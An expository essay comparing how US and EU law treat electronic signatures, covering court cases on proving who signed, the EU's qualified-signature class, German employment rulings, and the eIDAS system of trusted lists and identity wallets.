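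Two US courts reached different results on contracts with signatures from DocuSign, a widely used signing service. In *Newton v. American Debt Services* (2012), the company described how it sent the contract through DocuSign and how the customer opened it, created a signature and clicked to confirm. She had not denied signing, and the court accepted the proof. In *Fabian v. Renovate America* (2019), the homeowner, Rosa Fabian, did deny signing. According to Justia's *Fabian v. Renovate America, Inc*, she said that a finance company called her about solar panels, dealt with her only by phone and never gave her anything to sign. The company pointed to the DocuSign mark on the contract but offered no evidence of who had sent the contract, where it had gone, or how anyone had checked her identity. The court rejected the signature.

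The most detailed decision is the Supreme Court of Texas' *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd* from 2021. Aerotek, a staffing company, hired people only through an online system. Each candidate received a unique link by email, then chose a user ID, a password and security questions. Candidates could not complete the final step until they had signed every document, and the system recorded the time of each signature. Four workers who later sued for racial discrimination admitted completing the process, but swore in nearly identical statements that they had never seen the arbitration agreement. The log showed that one of them had signed the agreement at 11:56 on a November night, 27 minutes after signing a general consent to electronic documents.

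The trial judge believed the workers. A divided court of appeals upheld the ruling, partly because Aerotek's main witness managed the hiring system but was not a computer expert, and nobody from the software developer testified. The Supreme Court reversed, with one dissent. It reasoned that if nobody can create or change a record without secret credentials, the record can be attributed to the person who holds them. The workers offered only their denials, and the court held that reasonable people could not doubt Aerotek's evidence.

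Companies usually fail to prove who signed when they could have made the signature themselves. Macy's treated an employee's social security number, birth date and postcode as her signature. In 2011 a Washington appeals court saw no evidence that this information was unavailable to others, and sent the case back for further proceedings. Proskauer's *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture LLC* (2024) describes a California employer that could not show that only the employee could have placed her signature. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Nampeera v. CMG Mortgage* (2026), CMG appealed after a trial court found DocuSign's unique document number insufficient, because the plaintiffs swore that the company had created their email accounts and passwords.

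American courts later arrived, case by case, at a test much like the "sole control" condition in New Zealand's statute. But a company can satisfy the American test with an ordinary password system.

Leaving the method open has not settled every question. California's appeals courts, for example, disagree about whether proving an electronic signature is the same task as proving an ink one. Watson, in *California Court of Appeal Calls Into Question Evidentiary Value of Electronic Signatures*, suggested that companies consider using ink for arbitration agreements until the courts resolve the disagreement. That suggestion sits awkwardly with ESIGN, which was enacted more than twenty years ago to make paper unnecessary.

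### Did people use them?

Adoption is easier to describe than to measure. Determann wrote in 2021 that companies, consumers and governments increasingly signed electronically, and that the pandemic had sped this up. A few signing products had gained trust around the world without meeting the EU's requirements for qualified signatures. He cites a 2004 Census Bureau study that put electronic commerce at 24 percent of all transactions in American manufacturing. That figure is old, and it covers all electronic trade, much of which was probably automated orders between regular partners rather than contracts signed electronically.

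The court cases are a biased sample, but they show that the companies using electronic signatures included a department store, a car dealer, a medical group, a mortgage lender and a solar finance firm. Aerotek hires hundreds of thousands of people and has no paper alternative. Utah, by contrast, struggled to find one licensed certificate authority.

The two laws don't deserve all the credit, because American judges were already tolerant about form. In 1869 a New Hampshire court accepted a contract made by telegraph, and remarked that it made no difference whether the operator's pen was an inch long or a copper wire of a thousand miles. Determann also thinks American law has held adoption back. Neither act lists the documents that people can sign electronically, so a cautious business has to search many other statutes, and he believes this uncertainty is a key reason some still prefer ink.

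### Where the proof is kept

Anyone with a digitally signed contract, the certificate and suitable software can check the signature without asking the company that supplied the signing tool. A typed name contains nothing to check, so the evidence is in a log that records who logged in, from where and when. The signing service or the company that wanted the signature usually holds this log. Neither ESIGN nor UETA sets a common format for these logs.

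As a result, proof of a signature often depends on one vendor's records and on a witness who can explain them. Fabian's opponent lost because it had the contract but no account of what DocuSign had done. American Express had a similar problem in a 2005 bankruptcy case, *In re Vee Vinhnee*, where the judge excluded its billing records because its witness could not show that the company's computers stored and retrieved information accurately. Determann notes that few courts have cited the case, and thinks a fuller statement would probably have changed the result.

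Under ESIGN, if the law requires a written contract, a court may refuse to enforce an electronic one that the parties cannot keep and reproduce accurately. ESIGN has no equivalent rule for the logs used as evidence of who signed. A business therefore needs to export its logs along with its contracts if it changes its signing service or the service closes. The person who supposedly signed is in a weaker position, because she usually has to rely on records that her opponent holds.

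Some services reduce this dependence by sealing the finished file with their own digital signature, which lets anyone detect later changes to the text. But the certificate names the service, and the service's claim that a particular customer signed still depends on its own identity checks, which may involve only emailing a link.

This dependence is milder than Korea's because an American business can choose a different service for its next contract, though it cannot easily move the proof of its old contracts.

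### Was it better to leave the method open?

The main argument for the American model is that people can match the method to the risk. Towle thought that requiring strong security for every transaction, just because it is available, would burden commerce more than help it. Ink signatures were never very reliable either. She also argued that a law built on one technology would suffer from that technology's flaws, or from people's refusal to use it. Utah's experience supports her point about refusal. Emails, tick boxes, passwords and signing services have all produced valid signatures under the same two acts, without needing an amendment like India's.

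The first objection is that the parties learn whether their signing method was good enough only once they are in a dispute. Aerotek's workers signed in 2016 and 2017, but the courts did not decide until 2021 that they had. That decision settled only where the workers' discrimination claims would be heard.

Towle replied that the parties can agree in advance on a procedure for identifying each other, and that no single rule would suit all transactions. Agreeing in advance works well for companies that trade regularly but less well between strangers, because someone who denies signing the contract can also deny having agreed to the procedure. Aerotek avoided this difficulty only because its workers admitted signing the consent form.

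Critics can also object that the identity checks are weak, since anybody who can open another person's email may be able to sign in her name. Towle answered that courts can work with ordinary evidence, citing the case of Siddiqui, a visiting professor who nominated himself for a $500,000 science prize in other scientists' names. An appeals court accepted emails as his because they came from his address, used his nickname and contained details he would know. He had also made the same requests by phone.

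Determann replies that the *Fabian* court found no fault with electronic signatures as such, and would presumably have treated an unexplained ink signature the same way. This is only partly convincing. The Texas court pointed out that an expert, or a witness who knows the person's handwriting, can help to prove an ink signature. Neither can help with a typed name, so proving one depends more on the login records.

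The American model's best feature may be that it puts the risk of a weak method on the company relying on the signature. Utah's law made the key holder prove that she had not signed, while UETA makes the company that wants to enforce the signature prove that she did. In these cases the company had also chosen the signing system, so if it saved money on identity checks, it risked losing the contract. The reported cases may make this protection look stronger than it is, because they involve people who had lawyers and were already suing, while other customers may simply pay a bill for a contract they never signed.

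Determann would keep the law neutral and make it clearer. He wants Congress to adopt UETA's positive rule, whereas Towle had wanted the states to repeal UETA, because fifty slightly different versions would be worse than one federal act. Determann also wants legislatures to publish lists of which documents people can sign electronically and which need something more. These lists would remove much of the remaining doubt about form but would not settle attribution. An employer could look up whether an electronic arbitration agreement is allowed but would still need good login records to enforce one.

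## Why did Europe give one class of signature a higher status, and did people use it?

Since 1999 the European Union has given one class of electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. Member states had different rules about signatures, and the higher class let them accept each other's electronic signatures without rewriting their contract law. For years, though, hardly anyone used these signatures except to deal with public authorities, and use seems to have grown mainly where the state gave people documents to sign.

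### The higher class dates from 1999

The EU's top class of signature dates from the European Union's *Directive 1999/93/EC* (1999), though its creation is often dated to 2014. Article 5(1) required member states to treat an advanced electronic signature like a handwritten one if it was based on a qualified certificate and created by a "secure-signature-creation device", which in practice usually meant a smart card. The Directive had no name for this combination. Seven years later, the European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) called it a "qualified electronic signature".

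*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) put that name into law. It also applied directly in every member state, whereas the Directive had relied on national statutes, and it set up a system for checking signatures across borders.

A small change in wording mattered to users. The 1999 text required that a signer could keep the means of signing under her sole control. The 2014 text requires only that she can use the signing key under her sole control "with a high level of confidence", and an annex lets approved providers manage keys for their customers. A provider can therefore keep the key on its own servers while the customer signs from a phone, without a card or card reader.

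### Why the EU wanted it

By 1998, when the Commission proposed the Directive, several member states had passed or proposed electronic signature laws. According to the Directive's preamble, differing rules on the legal recognition of signatures and the accreditation of firms that issue certificates could become "a significant barrier" to electronic commerce.

The harder problem was that countries had different rules about handwriting. English courts had accepted rubber stamps, while German law, where it requires written form, normally requires a signature in the signer's own hand. The Directive left these national rules alone and defined one kind of electronic signature that every country had to treat as it treated a handwritten one. German and English courts could keep applying their own rules about handwriting, and neither had to decide whether a particular technology was good enough.

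The Directive set a minimum rule for all other signatures: courts could not reject one solely because it was electronic, lacked a qualified certificate or came from an unapproved device. This is close to the main rule of the American ESIGN Act, which Congress passed six months later.

The Directive also avoided some of the mistakes of Utah and Korea. Member states could not require certificate authorities to get permission before opening, although they had to supervise those that issued qualified certificates to the public. Liability was fairer than in Utah. An authority that issued a qualified certificate had to compensate anyone who reasonably relied on false information in it, unless it could prove that it had not been negligent. It could limit its liability by stating in the certificate what the certificate was for. The 2014 Regulation is less generous to people who sue a provider without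 qualified status, because they have to prove the negligence themselves.

The Directive's preamble called for an approach "open to various technologies". The Commission maintained in 2006 that the Directive was technology-neutral, but conceded that its definition of an advanced signature referred in practice mainly to public key infrastructure (PKI), as Aalberts and van der Hof had predicted.

### How UNCITRAL and Singapore built theirs

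Europe's class depends on who issued the certificate and who approved the device. Other legislators reached a higher class without either condition.

The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002), which UNCITRAL completed in 2001, accepts an electronic signature where a statute requires a signature, if the electronic one is as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose in light of all the circumstances. It presumes a signature is reliable under much the same conditions as New Zealand's statute does, but lets either side prove otherwise. Changes to the text have to be detectable only if the signature requirement exists partly to protect the text. A country may authorise a body to decide in advance which signatures are reliable enough.

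The Model Law and EU law differ in practice when a statute requires a signature and someone has used a basic electronic method. Under the Model Law, that person can argue in court that the method was adequate for a small transaction. EU law doesn't provide that argument. It only forbids courts to reject a signature *solely* because it is electronic or unqualified, and national law determines whether the signature satisfies the statute.

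Singapore's conditions are closer to Europe's. According to an explanatory note from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, a "secure" signature must be unique to the signer, identify her, be under her sole control and become invalid if the record changes. But the verification procedure can be either one specified by law or any commercially reasonable one the parties have agreed on, so two companies can give their own method the higher status by contract. Like Towle's similar proposal in America, this suits regular trading partners better than strangers.

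### One contract signed three ways

The table sets out the classes in current EU law.

| Class | Conditions | Effect under EU law | Where a statute demands written form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Any electronic data that a person uses to sign | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or unqualified | National law decides |
| Advanced electronic signature | Uniquely linked to the signer, able to identify her, made under her sole control, and reveals later changes | The same | National law decides |
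| Qualified electronic signature | Advanced, with a qualified certificate and an approved signing device | Equivalent to handwriting | Sufficient, unless national law excludes electronic form |

Suppose a Berlin workshop hires Jonas as a technician for one year at €3,600 a month. Under German law, an employment contract can take any form, even oral, but the one-year limit must be agreed in writing. If it is not, the contract and its salary remain valid, but the job becomes permanent.

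The workshop pays Jonas a salary of only €3,200, and its owner denies that she agreed to more. Because Jonas relies on the contract, he has to show under ordinary rules of evidence that she signed it.

1. **She typed her name.** The court cannot dismiss the contract because it is electronic. Jonas needs emails, witnesses or payslips to show that the name is hers and that the text still reads as it did when she signed.

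2. **She used an advanced signature.** Software can show that nobody has altered the text since someone signed it with a particular key. Jonas still has to prove that the key was the owner's and that nobody else controlled it. He will probably need records from the signing service, much as an American employer would.

3. **She used a qualified signature.** Jonas has to show that the signature meets the three conditions for the class. Software can do most of this, because the Regulation lists what a check must confirm. For instance, the certificate must have been valid and qualified at the time of signing, the device must have been an approved one, and the text must be unchanged. The court then treats the owner as it would if her ink signature were on the page.

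After a year, the workshop tells Jonas that his job is over. Now nobody denies signing. If the parties used typed names or advanced signatures, Jonas can keep his job, because neither counts as written form. If both used qualified signatures, the workshop will probably win.

On 28 September 2021 the Berlin Labour Court applied this rule to a mechatronics technician's fixed-term contract, which both sides had signed with an electronic signing tool. According to *Recent decision of the Berlin Labour Court* (2021), an account by the law firm Luther, the court held that a qualified signature needs a signing device certified under the EU Regulation, and the provider had no such certification. The end date was therefore invalid and the job became permanent. The employer lost because of the class of product it had chosen, and the court did not have to decide whether the parties had really agreed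 on a fixed term.

The Regional Labour Court of Berlin-Brandenburg was just as strict in March 2022. ADVANT Beiten's *A fixed-term employment contract is not effective where a scanned signature is used* (2022) describes a trade show hostess who had worked for a recruitment agency under 25 short contracts in four years. The last contract, for five days, had a scanned signature. The court held that a scan did not meet the requirement, even for so short a job.

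These rulings show that the higher class lets an employer check whether a product is on the approved list before hiring anyone. Aerotek, the staffing company in the Texas case, had to wait years for judges to assess its login system. But the employer needs to know that the rule exists, and if it uses the wrong product, the employee can become permanent.

### Where equality with handwriting stops

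Even a qualified signature did not give German employers complete certainty. The Berlin court assumed without deciding that a qualified signature would have been enough for a fixed term. Loschelder (2021), another law firm, noted that Germany's highest courts had not settled the point and that the legislative history gave some grounds for doubt. Pelke (2021), an editor at a German law journal, advised employers who were unsure to sign by hand on paper.

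On 7 March 2024, the Gera Labour Court became the first court to rule explicitly that a qualified electronic signature is valid for a fixed-term clause in an employment contract. The parties had used the qualified signature that Docusign sells alongside its simpler ones (Povedano Peramato 2024, *Formwirksame Befristungsabrede durch Verwendung einer qualifizierten elektronischen Signatur mittels „Docusign“?*). The main argument for this view is that the German Civil Code excludes electronic form for dismissals and termination agreements but not for fixed terms. Povedano Peramato found the argument convincing but pointed out that no highest court had confirmed it. In early 2025, Taylor Wessing's *Checkliste* (2025) still listed the question as disputed and gave the same warning about clauses that stop former employees from working for competitors.

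The rule on dismissals is lawful even though the Regulation equates qualified signatures with handwritten ones. The Regulation does not affect national rules about the form of contracts and other legal acts, so a country may require paper for a given document, and then even a qualified electronic signature is not enough. The drafters in 1999 had made the same concession, and without it they would have had to harmonise the contract law of fifteen countries.

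The EU Court of Justice has set a second boundary, which concerns evidence. The Bulgarian tax authority demanded about €349,000 in corporation tax and €98,500 in interest from a Bulgarian company, V.B. Trade. The authority had issued every audit document electronically, with qualified signatures. The company argued that the officials had not signed properly and asked the Bulgarian court to hear a computer expert. The tax authority replied that the Regulation made any challenge to a qualified signature inadmissible.

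The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber) of 29 February 2024* (2024) rejected the authority's argument. Once someone proves that a signature meets the conditions for the qualified class, its existence and authorship are established, but there is "no reason" to treat it better than a handwritten one. If national law lets people claim that a handwritten signature is a forgery, they must be able to make the same claim about a qualified one, under the same procedure. The Regulation also does not stop judges from finding an electronic signature invalid for reasons other than being electronic, as the court had already held in 2022 in another Bulgarian tax case, *Ekofrukt*.

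This result is sensible because the check proves only that somebody used the key, not that its owner did. If the tax authority had won, a person whose phone or card was stolen might have had no defence. That would have been worse than Utah's law, which let her try to overcome the presumption.

National law can still make the defence difficult. The German signature software company intarsys cites a provision of the German Code of Civil Procedure under which a successful check gives a document the appearance of authenticity. The supposed signer then has to present facts that cast serious doubt on its authenticity.

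### What the Commission found in 2006

By 2006 all 25 member states had adopted the Directive's general principles. The Commission concluded that the law had met the need for legal recognition of electronic signatures, and saw no clear reason to revise it. This conclusion was more about statutes than practice, because the Commission also reported that there was not yet enough case law to show how courts treated these signatures.

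The Commission wrote that people used qualified signatures "much less than expected". Out-Law (2006) reported that Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, said she was "not fully satisfied" with the take-up and that signatures still did not work well across borders. At the time, many European countries had only one issuer of qualified certificates or none.

Simpler kinds of electronic signature were spreading. The two main uses were government services and personal online banking. Most banks relied on one-time passwords, which customers typically got from a printed list or a small device. The Commission counted these as the simplest form of electronic signature, though many banks used them only to check who was logging in. Smart cards were more common in corporate banking and in payments between banks, where the sums were larger.

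Where certificates did exist, people could often use them for only one purpose. The Commission described "isolated" islands of applications, so a customer might need one certificate for her bank and another for her tax return.

Smart cards and readers were expensive to distribute. Archiving was also a burden, because some laws require companies to keep documents for more than 30 years, and they must still be able to read the files and check the signatures at the end. The Commission also noted that the Directive had no rules on how certificate authorities should recognise one another.

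### Was the problem economic?

The Commission thought the main reason for slow take-up was economic. Service providers had "little incentive" to develop signatures that worked for many applications, and preferred solutions for their own services. Liability was one reason, because a provider such as a bank did not want customers to use its device to sign things unrelated to the bank.

A bank that gives its customers smart cards pays for the cards, the readers and the identity checks. If the cards also work for tax returns and employment contracts, the tax office and the employers save money, while the bank gains nothing and may have to compensate them if it has identified someone wrongly. The Directive added to the problem by making issuers of qualified certificates to the public liable to strangers who relied on them. A bank could avoid that liability by running a closed system under contract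 with its own customers. The Directive's liability rule protected the public better than Utah's, but it also gave banks a reason to stay out of the public market.

The banks' choices fit this explanation. They paid for smart cards in corporate banking, where they would bear much of the loss from fraud, and chose cheap passwords for households.

But the explanation covers only the companies that supply signatures and leaves out their customers. Suppose that a card and reader cost Jonas €60 and save him €2 in postage and printing each time he signs something. He would have to sign 30 documents to break even, and most people would take many years to sign 30 contracts. If only his bank accepts the card, he may never reach that number. Shops and employers do not adapt their systems because few customers have cards, and few customers buy cards because few places accept them. The Commission recognized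 this when it wrote that a multi-purpose signature needs a critical mass of users, but it treated the problem mainly as one for suppliers.

A subsidy to the banks would therefore probably not have been enough. A better card would probably not have been enough either if Europeans were as content as Americans with their existing ways of buying things online.

The higher status may also have done some damage. Many companies wrongly believed that they needed qualified signatures to comply with the law, and spent money designing complicated systems when an ordinary signature would have been enough. This is a version of the effect UNCITRAL warned about, in which approval of one method casts suspicion on the others. The Directive's minimum rule should have prevented it, but a cautious company wants a signature that is certain to be valid, and that was always the expensive qualified one.

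### Legal status or government demand?

The legal status was the same throughout the EU, so it can't explain why some countries issued many more qualified certificates than others. Government promotion explains this much better. In the few countries with many certificates in the early 2000s, some form of official promotion accounted for almost all of them, and there was little sign of demand from ordinary customers.

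Estonia and Italy are the usual examples of success, though they removed different obstacles. Estonia put a signing key on its compulsory identity card from 2002, so nearly every adult had the means to sign without buying anything. Italy required companies to sign their business register filings digitally, which gave companies and their accountants a reason to get certificates.

Neither case is a clean experiment. Estonia is small and moved much of its administration online at the same time, and people may sign on government websites because they trust them. Counts of certificates also exaggerate use, because an identity card carries a certificate whether or not its holder ever signs anything. Still, the pattern matches what happened elsewhere. Utah gave digital signatures legal status without demand for them and got almost no users, while Korean certificates spread widely only after banks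 started requiring them.

The Commission's 2006 statement that legislation cannot create demand for PKI is too strong. Korea shows that a government or regulator can create as much use as it likes by refusing people who sign in any other way. But a law cannot create demand simply by declaring a signature valid.

Many European authorities accepted only signatures with qualified certificates from accredited issuers, although accreditation was meant to be voluntary. This brought users to qualified signatures, but it closed the market to issuers without accreditation and encouraged each country to build systems for its own citizens. The Directive allowed additional requirements in the public sector only if they were objective, proportionate and no obstacle to cross-border services, but many governments seem to have exceeded these limits.

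In Germany, the state gave people few occasions to use the higher status, and employers seem to have used it little. They had a legal reason to buy qualified signatures, because statutes required written form for several common clauses. Yet nearly a quarter of a century passed between the Directive and the Gera ruling, the first to decide explicitly whether a qualified signature was enough for a fixed term. This is only indirect evidence of low use, since undisputed contracts do not reach court. But if employers had commonly signed fixed-term contracts this way, one of them would probably have had to defend the practice sooner.

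The German legislature has reduced the need for qualified signatures by relaxing the rules on what form documents must take. According to Taylor Wessing, employers can now generally give staff the statement of their working conditions in text form, which needs no signature. The employee must be able to open, save and print the document, and the employer must ask for confirmation of receipt. Text form is also generally enough for contracts that end when the employee reaches retirement age. For these documents, dropping the signature requirement is simpler than persuading millions of people to obtain a qualified signature.

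The EU is now trying to remove the cost of qualified signatures for individuals. The Regulation, as amended in 2024, requires every member state to provide a digital identity wallet, an app that stores a person's official identity data, within two years of the detailed rules taking effect. The wallet must let everyone make qualified signatures for free, although states may limit this to non-professional purposes. Nobody has to use the wallet, and services may not disadvantage people who refuse.

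The wallet will be the best test of the economic explanation since 1999, because Jonas will no longer have to pay €60 for a card. The workshop will still have to pay for its own signature and adapt its hiring system, and Jonas will still sign only a few contracts in a decade. If Estonia, Italy and Korea are a good guide, he will sign with the wallet mainly when a public office or a bank asks him to. The Regulation requires the Commission to assess demand and use within two years of the wallets' launch.

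## What made signatures work across borders?

The 1999 Directive gave qualified signatures the same status throughout the EU, but it provided no practical way to check whether a foreign signature was qualified. The EU mostly solved that problem between 2014 and 2016 by requiring countries to publish machine-readable lists of approved providers and by specifying the file formats that public offices must accept. Audits, identity checks and the approval of some signing devices stayed partly national, and most later problems arose in those areas.

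### Equal in law but hard to check

In 2010, a small Hungarian company bidding for a Portuguese government contract could sign its bid electronically, but the Portuguese office might reject the signature because of a national rule or because the office's software could not process it. The company would then have to print several copies and send them by courier, while its Portuguese competitors uploaded a file.

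Before proposing a new law in June 2012, the Commission consulted a panel of small firms and found that only 11% used electronic signatures in cross-border dealings. Many of the others may have had little business abroad, so the figure alone is weak evidence of obstacles, but firms on the panel complained about the lack of common rules.

Standards were part of the problem. The Directive contained none, but it let the Commission publish references to standards, and products that followed them were presumed to comply. The Commission published these references only in July 2003, three and a half years after the Directive and two years after the deadline for member states to apply it. By 2012 the references were out of date, because people had begun to sign with mobile phones and through providers' servers, which the standards did not clearly cover.

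The Directive also let governments set extra requirements for signatures used in the public sector. Governments could cite this clause to justify almost any barrier to foreign signatures, which went further than its drafters intended. The Commission concluded that it could not act against those barriers.

Supervision also varied widely. Some countries only required a certificate authority to send the supervisor a notification letter, while others required regular full audits. A Portuguese official looking at a Hungarian certificate could not tell how carefully anyone had examined its issuer. Some countries also invented their own categories of signature. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021), an evaluation of the law that replaced the Directive, mentions a "universal" signature in Bulgaria and a "secure" one in Lithuania and Poland. These categories differed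 only in name, but they confused the market.

The clearest conflict concerned time stamps, which prove that a document existed at a certain moment. The Directive did not regulate them, so countries wrote their own rules. An Austrian ordinance specified the technical parameters and algorithms that an approved time-stamping service had to use, and a Romanian decision of October 2008 specified different ones. A provider that wanted its time stamps to count in both countries had to meet contradictory requirements.

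Each of these rules probably gave people legal certainty at home, but having two of them hurt cross-border trade. A common European rule naming either method would have served that trade better. The harm in Korea was different, because a single rule there tied the whole country to one product.

### How a provider becomes qualified

The 2014 Regulation, usually called eIDAS, has applied to signatures since July 2016. It also covers related services, such as electronic seals, which do for an organisation what a signature does for a person, and time stamps. It calls all of these "trust services". A company that wants to sell qualified certificates goes through four steps.

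1. **Audit.** The company hires an accredited auditor, which the Regulation calls a conformity assessment body, to check its security, staff and procedures against the Regulation. The company pays for the audit and has to repeat it at least every two years.

2. **Supervision.** It sends the auditor's report to the supervisory body of its own country. That body decides whether to grant qualified status, normally within three months.

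3. **Listing.** The country adds the company and its approved services to its trusted list, a published, machine-readable list of the providers whose certificates others must accept. The company may not start selling qualified certificates until its entry appears.

4. **Recognition.** Every other member state then has to recognise these certificates without asking for another audit or licence.

Countries had published lists of supervised providers since 2009, mainly to help government websites handle foreign signatures. The 2014 Regulation gave the lists legal force, because a new provider becomes qualified only once it is listed.

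A list of providers does not help if the receiving software cannot read the signed file, so the Commission also set rules on formats. Its Decision 2015/1506 lists signature formats for PDF, XML and a general-purpose encoding called CMS, along with a container that holds a document and its signature in one file. A public office that requires an advanced signature for an online service must accept at least these formats. The Regulation also forbids public offices from demanding anything stricter than a qualified signature for cross-border use of such a service, which removed the main excuse for rejecting foreign signatures.

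The format specifies where in the file software finds the signature and the certificate. It also leaves room for a time stamp and for evidence that the certificate had not been revoked.

Under the Decision, a public office must also accept an unlisted format if the country where the signer's provider is based offers a way to check it online, free of charge and in a form that foreigners can understand. The side that wants to use an unusual format therefore has to supply the tool for checking it. This works much like a presumption of conformity.

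Decision 2016/650 lists standards for testing signing-key devices that signers keep themselves, in practice mostly smart cards. It lists none for keys held on a provider's server. The Regulation let national certification bodies test server-based devices by their own methods, provided they told the Commission and reached a comparable level of security.

### Checking a Hungarian signature in Lisbon

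Suppose the Hungarian company bids again under the new rules. Its director, Éva, signs a PDF with a qualified signature and uploads it to the Portuguese tender website. The software in Lisbon then does the following.

1. **It reads the file.** Because the PDF follows one of the listed formats, the software can find the signature, Éva's certificate and any time stamp.

2. **It checks the text.** It verifies the signature against the bid, as Ben's software did with Ann's contract.

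3. **It finds the Hungarian list.** The certificate names an issuer that the Lisbon office has never heard of. The software downloads the Commission's "list of trusted lists", which gives the address of each national list and the certificates for checking that it is genuine. The Commission publishes the certificates for its own list in the EU's Official Journal, so the software has a known starting point.

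4. **It looks up the issuer.** The software checks the seal on the Hungarian list and searches for the service that signed Éva's certificate. The list records when each service gained or lost its status. A certificate can therefore still pass if its issuer was qualified at the time and closed later.

5. **It checks for cancellation.** It asks the issuer whether Éva's certificate was still valid when she signed, or reads the evidence stored in the file.

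6. **It checks the device.** A qualified certificate has to contain a machine-readable statement if the key is in an approved device. The software reads that statement and does not examine the device itself.

If everything matches, the software reports a qualified signature. Nobody in Lisbon needs to know Hungarian law, call the issuer or sign an agreement with it. The Commission publishes free software for these checks, so a small public office does not have to write its own.

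Here the chain of certificates ends with lists that governments and the European Commission maintain, so a mistake in one national list can cause software in every other country to give wrong results. The check also shows only that Éva's key signed the bid, not that she has the power to bind her company. The Commission noted that a qualified signature does not need a time stamp. Without one, the date of signing may be whatever the signer's own computer supplied.

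### What the 2021 evaluation found

On 28 April 2021 there were 202 active qualified providers in 29 of the 30 countries that apply the Regulation, up from 150 in mid-2016. Spain had 36 and Denmark had none.

These totals overstate the growth in signature services. The number of services issuing qualified certificates for signatures was 146 in both July 2016 and July 2020. All the growth came from other services. Qualified time-stamping services rose from 17 to 106, and services issuing certificates for seals rose from 9 to 98. The Regulation was the first EU law to cover both, so some of this growth may be existing firms getting a new label for what they already sold. Still, time-stamping companies no longer had to choose between Austrian and Romanian rules, and this probably encouraged some of them.

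The number of providers also doesn't measure how many signatures crossed a border. The Commission had no good data on that and relied mostly on opinion. In its public consultation, 57% of respondents agreed that signatures had become interoperable, while 26% thought the Regulation had failed to achieve this for trust services generally. Among the providers it surveyed, 30% did not believe the law had increased interoperability, and some stakeholders said standards bodies would have done the same work anyway. But a standards body cannot make a Portuguese tender office accept a Hungarian signature or give a government's list legal effect. The sceptics may be right about formats, since standards bodies had already written most of them.

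A few countries still set their own requirements for what a certificate must contain, so a company active in several countries could need several types of certificate.

The audits caused more concern. Auditors for trust services were based in only 12 member states. Their reports varied so much in quality that some supervisory bodies did not trust them and re-examined providers themselves. More than 40% of the providers that answered the survey disagreed that countries verified qualified status consistently. Several stakeholders feared a "race to the bottom", in which providers choose the cheapest or most lenient auditor.

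Identity checks had the same weakness. A provider may verify a customer in person or by another method that its own country recognises. Supervisors disagreed about whether remote methods, such as a video call, were as good as meeting the customer. The question became urgent during the pandemic, when many people could not meet in person.

Mutual recognition makes these differences matter more. If one country accepts a weak video check, a fraudster can go to a provider there and get a certificate in someone else's name, and courts in Berlin and Lisbon must give it the same status as any other qualified certificate. Under the 1999 Directive, lax supervision did most of its damage at home, because foreign offices often refused the certificate. The evaluation reports no such frauds, so although people had good reason to fear a race to the bottom, the Commission had not measured one.

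Device standards had fallen behind practice. The industry told the Commission that few people used smart cards for signing and that signing through a provider's server had become the norm. The 2016 Decision covered smart cards in detail but left server signing to national certification bodies, which set up separate schemes. This fragmented the market for the devices that most new customers were using.

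The European Commission could have prevented much of this. The 2014 Regulation let it list standards for audits, identity checks, certificates and other matters, but it mostly chose not to. Stakeholders complained that they had expected standards under eleven provisions and got none. The Commission had always called the law technology-neutral, but it acknowledged in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021) that the aim of staying neutral, together with the missing standards, had led countries to interpret the same requirements differently.

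The report also found that the Regulation had given people legal certainty about liability, proof and the effect of trust services. The two findings are compatible because a buyer of a qualified signature knew what legal effect it would have, but a company that wanted to sell one could not be sure what its supervisor would require.

### Which parts had to match

The same Regulation tried a different approach to logging in. Many governments give citizens an electronic identity, such as a card with a chip, for using public websites. The Regulation let each country keep its own system and register it with the Commission, after which other countries had to accept it on their public websites. To connect the systems, each country was to run a gateway, called a node, that translated between its technology and a common message format.

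Cross-border logins worked badly. By September 2020, 22 of the 30 countries could receive logins from abroad, and only 14 member states had registered a system that their citizens could use in other countries. The Commission tested seven important kinds of public service, such as those a person needs when moving abroad, and found that only 14% of providers accepted foreign logins. In six countries that supplied data, including Sweden, the nodes handled about 63,000 cross-border logins in 2020. In 2019, Sweden's bank-run identity system processed 4.1 billion requests.

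Comparing logins with signatures is not quite fair, because the login rules took effect two years later, registration was voluntary, and fewer than 4% of working-age EU citizens lived in another member state, so demand was always going to be small. But some of the failures had other causes. Many websites would only open an account for someone with a national registry number, which some countries do not issue, so a foreigner could pass every technical check and still be unable to log in. The countries shared a message format but had not agreed on what the messages had to contain.

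Website certificates failed for another reason. The Regulation created a qualified certificate that tells visitors which company runs a website, and its issuers appear on the same trusted lists as issuers of signature certificates. Browser makers refused to recognise these certificates because they cared more about a secure connection to the right web address than about the legal identity behind it. Public offices had to accept foreign signatures, but no law required browser makers to use the trusted lists, even though software could read them. Korean certificate authorities had met the same obstacle when browsers left them off their own lists.

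These cases suggest that three things had to be the same everywhere for signatures to work across borders: a format that software could read, a list of trusted issuers, and a fixed set of checks that gave the same result in Lisbon as in Budapest. Someone also had to have a duty to accept that result.

Devices could vary much more. Suppose Éva replaces her smart card with an app that has her provider's server sign for her. The Lisbon software runs the same six steps and needs no update, because it only checks whether the device is approved. This is why remote signing could spread even though the standards did not cover it.

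Business models could also vary. Estonia puts a signing key on its identity card, while other countries leave the market to private firms. The software processes a certificate the same way whether someone bought it or the state gave it away. Countries could even have kept different ways of checking a customer's identity, as long as each was about equally hard to fool.

The software checks only that an auditor and a supervisor gave their approval, so approval has to mean roughly the same thing in every country. That is difficult without some common standards. The EU could leave the choice of device open, but it could not safely let each country decide how secure an approved device must be.

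### Making the standards compulsory

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (June 2021) called the system for trust services "rather successful" but proposed more uniform rules. It would make the running of remote signing devices a trust service in its own right. It would also rely mainly on digital identity wallets, rather than login nodes, for cross-border identity. The wallets would have to meet common technical standards in every country.

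The proposal made optional steps mandatory. According to the text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2021)281*, the Commission "shall" set the technical specifications and reference standards for wallets within six months of the law taking effect.

The April 2024 law kept this approach and applied it to signatures. The 2014 text allowed the Commission to list standards for qualified certificates. The new text requires it to do so by 21 May 2025, and sets similar duties for checking signatures, verifying customers' identity and managing remote devices. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. For ordinary advanced signatures, the Commission only has to assess whether a list is necessary.

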